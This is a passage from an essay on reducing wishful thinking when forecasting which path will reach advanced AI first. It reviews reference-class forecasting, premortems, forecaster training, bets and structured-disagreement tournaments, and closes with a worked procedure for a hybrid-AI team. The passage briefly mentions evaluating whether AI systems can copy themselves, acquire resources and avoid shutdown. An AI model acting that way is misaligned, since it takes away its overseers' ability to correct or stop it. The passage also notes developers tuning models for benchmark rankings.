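Crox checked Cotra's figure against data, but nobody can yet do the same for the probability that a particular path will reach advanced AI first. Forecasters therefore have to guard against preference while making the estimate. Most of the evidence for the remedies comes from construction projects, student experiments and political forecasts, and few researchers have measured whether a remedy reduces wishful thinking in particular.

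### Reference-class forecasting

A forecaster can set aside the details of a plan and ask how similar projects turned out. *Curbing cost overruns in infrastructure investment* (Park, 2021) describes this method as picking a group of comparable past projects, working out the distribution of their results, and placing the new project within it. The method targets the planning fallacy. It also leaves less room for preference, because the estimate starts from records rather than a story about how the work will go.

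Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies the planning of large projects, brought the method into public works. He reports in *From Nobel Prize to project management* that the American Planning Association endorsed it in 2005. One of its first uses was on the Edinburgh tram, where it raised the budget from £320 million to £400 million, which should have had an 80% chance of being enough. The tram opened in 2014 on a shorter line than planned and cost £776 million. The correction was clearly much too small in this case, although one overrun does not refute an 80% forecast.

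British officials have had to correct for optimism since 2003. Under HM Treasury's *The Green Book 2026* (2026), they must raise their estimates of cost and time at the start of an appraisal and lower their estimates of benefits. They should base the size of the correction on their own organisation's past errors, but can use generic figures if they have no such records. For equipment and development projects, the generic figures in HM Treasury's *Supplementary Green Book Guidance* are 10% to 200% for added cost and 10% to 54% for added time. The upper figures are average past errors at an early stage of planning, not worst cases.

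Officials can reduce the correction as they learn more. In HM Treasury's *Green Book supplementary guidance examples of appraisal calculations*, an unusual engineering project is estimated to cost £100 million, and the standard addition of 66% raises this to £166 million. The planners then identify a risk that would cost £30 million and spend £10 million to prevent it. They may now cut the addition to £36 million, which makes the total £146 million, including the £10 million spent on prevention. AI developers could follow the same rule and reduce an outsider's correction only when they can name the problem they have solved.

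This kind of correction can improve a schedule only if the design works. Adding 54% to Lenat's 1989 schedule for Cyc would have moved the predicted turning point from the end of 1994 to about 1997, but that date would also have been wrong.

Park compared 39 large British transport projects, all approved after the 2003 rule, with an earlier Treasury study of 50 large public projects. The average cost overrun fell from 38% in the earlier study to 5%. British planners had set budgets that should have been enough half the time, and 62% of the projects stayed within them. In the United States, where planners did not use the method, they set budgets that should have been enough 70% of the time, but only 53% of 68 projects stayed within them.

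The earlier Treasury study was not limited to transport, and Park could include only completed projects, which leaves out some of the worst. Adding 31% to every budget would also have cut the average overrun from 38% to 5%, even if planners had learned nothing about which projects were risky. Individual British projects still ranged from 58% under budget to 176% over. There is therefore good evidence that the method can correct an average, but much weaker evidence that it improves the forecast for any one project.

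Flyvbjerg thought reference class forecasting had little potential when planners understate costs on purpose, but Kahneman told Park that it would still help if independent agencies did the check. AI companies that publish early dates to attract money raise the same problem, because a company that chooses its own reference class can choose a flattering one.

In *Reference class forecasting* (2025), Cantarelli, Davis and colleagues reviewed 61 papers and found generally favourable but mixed results. In a study of 57 hydropower projects, reference class forecasting would have stopped some good dams as well as some bad ones, with no overall economic gain. Another study, of 52 projects, found that a narrower reference class makes forecasts more accurate but also less reliable, because it contains fewer cases. Some researchers doubt that bias is the main cause of overruns, and blame complexity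 and ordinary error instead.

Reference class forecasting is easier to apply to a team's own milestones than to a development path, because people can't agree on which class a path belongs to. If a team's last ten milestones took an average of 1.5 times as long as planned, it can multiply its next estimate by 1.5.

### Considering the opposite

Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984), in *Considering the opposite*, tested a remedy for people's tendency to judge unwelcome evidence more harshly than welcome evidence. They gave supporters and opponents of the death penalty two studies of whether it deters murder, one with evidence that it does and one with evidence that it doesn't. Participants given no special instructions rated the study that agreed with them as better research and came away holding their original view more strongly.

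Telling participants to be as fair and unbiased as possible did little to reduce their bias. Others were told to ask themselves, at each step, whether they would have judged the study the same way if it had produced the opposite result, and this largely removed the bias. The specific instruction also worked better than the general one in a second experiment, on how people test their impressions of someone's personality.

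The remedy suits AI research. An engineer who dismisses a failed test of a hybrid system because the sample was small can ask whether the sample would have seemed too small if the test had succeeded. But Lord and colleagues measured how evenly people treated evidence, not whether their conclusions became more accurate.

The same habit can weaken the effect of a number that someone has already suggested. *Overcoming the Inevitable Anchoring Effect* (Mussweiler et al., 2000) reports that car experts were less influenced by a suggested price for a used car when they had to give reasons against it. A forecaster who has just read "AGI by 2027" could write down why 2027 might be wrong before choosing a date.

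Asking people for too many reasons their estimate might be wrong can backfire. Sanna, Schwarz and Stocker (2002) asked people to think of ways a past event could have turned out differently. People who had to list ten found it hard, and became more convinced that the real outcome had been inevitable. It is probably better to ask for two or three serious objections than for ten.

### Imagining that the project has failed

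In a premortem, a team imagines that its project has already failed and writes down why. The exercise targets the habit of planning only for success. It also gives junior staff a reason to voice doubts that might otherwise seem disloyal.

The usual scientific support for the premortem is an experiment by Mitchell, Russo and Pennington (1989), *Back to the Future*. People gave more reasons for an event, and more concrete ones, when they treated it as certain than as merely possible. Whether they imagined looking back on it or forward to it mattered much less. In 2007 the psychologist Gary Klein, who devised the premortem, wrote in *Harvard Business Review* that this research had found a 30% improvement in people's ability to correctly identify reasons for future outcomes. But the experiment counted and classified reasons, and did not test whether they were correct.

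Klein and two colleagues later asked 178 people to assess a plan for dealing with a flu epidemic. A premortem lowered their confidence in the plan more than listing its strengths and weaknesses did. Lower confidence is an improvement only if people were too confident before. Spelling out the ways a plan could fail can also make failure seem too likely, so a team that does this should spend as long imagining how the plan might succeed.

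### Training and combining forecasters

The largest experiments on forecasting took place between 2011 and 2015, when IARPA, a research agency for the American intelligence services, ran a tournament on world politics. The psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers helped lead the winning team, the Good Judgment Project. They recruited thousands of volunteers and randomly assigned some to receive training in base rates, averaging and common biases.

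The training took less than an hour. Chang and colleagues (2016) found that it improved accuracy, as measured by the Brier score, by 6% to 11% in each of the four years. A forecaster who would have scored 0.20 without the training would have scored about 0.18 to 0.19 with it. The gain is small but unusually well established, because forecasters were randomly assigned to receive the training.

Teamwork also helped, as did grouping the most accurate 2% of forecasters as "superforecasters". According to Tetlock and Gardner's *Superforecasting* (2015), the project's combined forecasts beat an official comparison group by 60% in the first year and 78% in the second. These figures reflect the combined effect of training, teamwork, selection and statistical methods, so they do not measure how much bias each removed.

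Combining forecasts cancels errors that differ from person to person, but it cannot cancel a wish that everyone shares. Suppose each forecaster's estimate is 10 percentage points too high because of a shared hope, and also has an independent random error of about 20 points. For the average of n forecasters, the expected squared error is

10² + 20²/n.

The typical error (the square root of this figure) is 22 points for one forecaster and 11 for the average of 25. Adding forecasters who share the same hope will never bring it below 10 points.

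One of the project's methods could amplify the error caused by a shared hope. Average forecasts tend to be too close to 50% when each person knows only part of the evidence, so the project moved them further away. A simple version of this adjustment squares the odds, which turns 70% into 84%. If the right answer is 50% and a shared hope has raised the average to 60%, the same adjustment raises it to 69%.

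Skill at political forecasting may not carry over to AI. Sarma and colleagues describe an experiment that the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt ran from 2021 to 2023, in which superforecasters underestimated progress on AI tests by more than the other groups did. Machine-learning researchers' forecasts improved in the second year, but the superforecasters' forecasts were still too low. Choosing forecasters for their record in other fields can remove one source of bias, but the group may still need people who know AI.

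### Bets and scores

A bet makes exaggeration costly. Someone who says that scaling has an 80% chance of leading to advanced AI should be glad to risk $3 to win $1, since by their own estimate they would gain 20 cents on average. If they refuse, they may not believe the 80%, though they may also dislike gambling or doubt that anyone will settle the bet fairly.

Payment seems to reduce insincere answers more than sincere bias. Bullock, Gerber and colleagues (2015) found that small payments for correct answers removed more than half of the gap between Democrats and Republicans on factual questions about politics. Some of those people evidently knew more than their first answers suggested. But the football fans stayed too optimistic about their teams even when Simmons and Massey offered large rewards for accuracy.

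The penalty for inaccurate forecasts must also outweigh what a forecaster gains by exaggerating. Suppose a founder privately gives a design a 40% chance but announces 80%. This adds (0.8 − 0.4)², or 0.16, to the founder's expected Brier score. If the founder pays $1,000 per point, the exaggeration costs $160, which would hardly matter to someone trying to raise $50 million.

### Structured disagreement about AI

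Another remedy is to make people with opposing views question one another. The Forecasting Research Institute tried this in 2022 with its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The 169 participants were 89 superforecasters and 80 experts on AI and other dangers. They first made their own forecasts, then discussed them in teams, and later joined teams that mixed the two groups. The institute offered prizes for accurate forecasts and persuasive arguments.

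Months of discussion did little to bring the AI experts and superforecasters closer together. At the end, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. Nobody knows yet which group was closer, but some of the shorter-term forecasts have been tested. The superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the AI experts gave it 8.6%. AI reached that standard in July 2025, so both groups had been too sceptical.

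The institute then ran a smaller and more intensive project, reported in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024). It brought together 11 people who were concerned about AI and 11 sceptics, most of them superforecasters. Over eight weeks they read the same material, met online and wrote summaries of each other's arguments. The concerned group's median probability of an AI catastrophe by 2100 (extinction or a collapse nearly as severe) fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' median rose from 0.1% to 0.12%.

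The groups agreed on more than you would expect from these figures. Both thought AI would probably surpass people at most economically important mental work by 2100, giving median probabilities of 90% and 88%. The concerned group gave a 40% chance to a wider set of bad outcomes from AI over the next thousand years, and the sceptics gave 30%. Much of their disagreement was about how quickly powerful AI would lead to disaster.

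Participants also looked for cruxes, questions whose answers would change their minds. The best one that could be settled by 2030 was whether independent evaluators would find that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Rosenberg and colleagues estimated that learning the answer would narrow the gap between the groups by only about 5% on average.

These results give little reason to hope that debate will remove a preference. But they don't show that the participants were attached to their views, because people with different assumptions about how the world works can remain far apart without wishful thinking. Neither project covered the question of which path would come first. A similar exercise for scaling and hybrids might do better, since the two sides could test the same systems on the same problems within a year or two.

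### Forecasters who do not work for developers

Sarma and colleagues argue that forecasting institutions should be independent of the companies whose futures they predict. They cite FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems for AI. OpenAI funded it and had access to most of the problems and solutions, but the mathematicians who wrote them learned this only on the day OpenAI announced its o3 model's results. In another case, Meta submitted a specially tuned version of its Llama 4 Maverick model to a public ranking that differed substantially from the version it released.

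The drawback is that independent forecasters have less information. As Sarma and colleagues acknowledge, the best evidence of how far AI has automated AI research is in the companies' private records, such as experiment logs and measurements of productivity. Suppose a developer's estimates are 15 points too high with a random error of 10 points, while an outsider's estimates are unbiased but have a random error of 20. The developer's typical error is 18 points and the outsider's is 20, so the developer is slightly more accurate despite the bias.

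The average of the two estimates would have a typical error of about 13 points if their random errors were independent. This is a reason to use both, and to have the outsider make an estimate before seeing the developer's. Sarma and colleagues propose that companies record their data in standard formats and share it with regulators or trusted evaluators, perhaps through a consortium. They expect companies to hesitate, because each would fear revealing information to competitors or regulators. Forecasters who are independent of the companies may still be biased, since they and AI researchers often share friends, funders and assumptions.

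### A procedure for a team building a hybrid

A team that combines neural networks with symbolic rules could use several of these methods together. The figures in this example are invented, and nobody seems to have tested the whole procedure.

The team begins by writing down what it wants. Its members hope that a hybrid will reach AGI first, by 2035, and they own shares in the company. Their private estimate of the hybrid's chance of coming first is 40%. No direct evidence shows that writing down a preference reduces its effect, and in an experiment by Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), advisers who disclosed a conflict of interest gave more distorted advice than those who did not. The team should therefore treat the note as a warning to whoever checks the estimate, and still complete the remaining steps.

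Next, the team lists the paths and writes down tests for telling them apart. The list includes a leftover category and an entry for no AGI. The fault-tree experiments support making the list full, but they don't support any particular figure for the leftover category.

Three outsiders who have not seen the team's figures then fill in the same list. They may look at how often earlier AI programmes reached their main goals and at how far each path has come. They give hybrids 8%, 12% and 20%, and after discussion settle on 12%. Evidence from construction projects supports reference-class forecasting, but nobody has shown that it works for paths to AGI.

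The team may now adjust the outsiders' estimate using what it knows. It has unpublished results that it considers twice as likely if a hybrid will come first as they would be otherwise. The outsiders gave a hybrid a 12% chance of coming first, which is odds of 12 to 88. Doubling those odds gives 24 to 88, or about 21%, and the other probabilities shrink in proportion.

| Entry | Team's first estimate | Outsiders' estimate | With the team's evidence |
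|---|---|---|---|
| Scaling | 35% | 55% | 49% |
| Hybrids | 40% | 12% | 21% |
| New ideas | 12% | 12% | 11% |
| Brain emulation | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Leftover category | 4% | 10% | 9% |
| AGI never arrives | 8% | 10% | 9% |

To defend its original 40%, the team would need evidence about five times as likely if a hybrid will come first as it would be otherwise. Someone outside the team should judge whether the results are that strong by asking, as in Lord and colleagues' test, whether the team would have trusted the same experiment if it had gone the other way.

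The team then names two observations that would lower its 21% estimate. The first is that a network without hand-written rules matches the hybrid on a private set of long planning problems by the end of 2027. The team gives this a 30% chance if a hybrid will come first and 60% if not. The second is that the hybrid still mistranslates more than one in ten unfamiliar problems into symbols, which the team gives a 25% chance if a hybrid will come first and 50% if not. Either observation would halve the odds, lowering the estimate to 12%. Both together would lower it to 6%, if neither made the other more likely.

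Under the same figures, the team must raise its estimate if no network matches the hybrid by the deadline. It multiplies the odds by 0.7/0.4, which raises the estimate from 21% to 32%. If the team would lower its estimate after a failure but not raise it after a success, it has misstated its beliefs.

No experiment has tested this step on AI forecasts, but medicine offers a parallel. Kaplan and Irvin (2015) examined large American trials of treatments for heart disease. Before 2000, 17 of 30 trials reported a significant benefit. After 2000, when researchers had to register their main measure of success in advance, only 2 of 25 did. Other things also changed, so registration may explain only part of the fall.

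The team gives its numbers, reasons and date to someone outside the company, for example "1 January 2027: hybrids first, 21%". Memory is a poor substitute for a written record. Fischhoff and Beyth (1975) asked people to predict the results of President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union, and later asked them to recall their predictions. When people believed an event had happened, they tended to remember giving it a higher probability than they had. A written record from 1984 would show whether Lenat gave Cyc a 10 to 20% chance at the start.

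Finally, the team reviews the estimate every six months, whether or not there has been news. A fixed schedule keeps the team from reopening the question only after disappointing results. In the Good Judgment Project's tournaments, people who revised often and in small steps were more accurate, although this may be because careful forecasters revise more often. Suppose that at the end of 2027 a plain network has matched the hybrid, but the hybrid's translation errors have fallen below one in ten. The first result halves the odds of 24 to 88, and the second multiplies them by 0.75/0.5, which gives a probability of 17%. The team records the new figure beside the old one.
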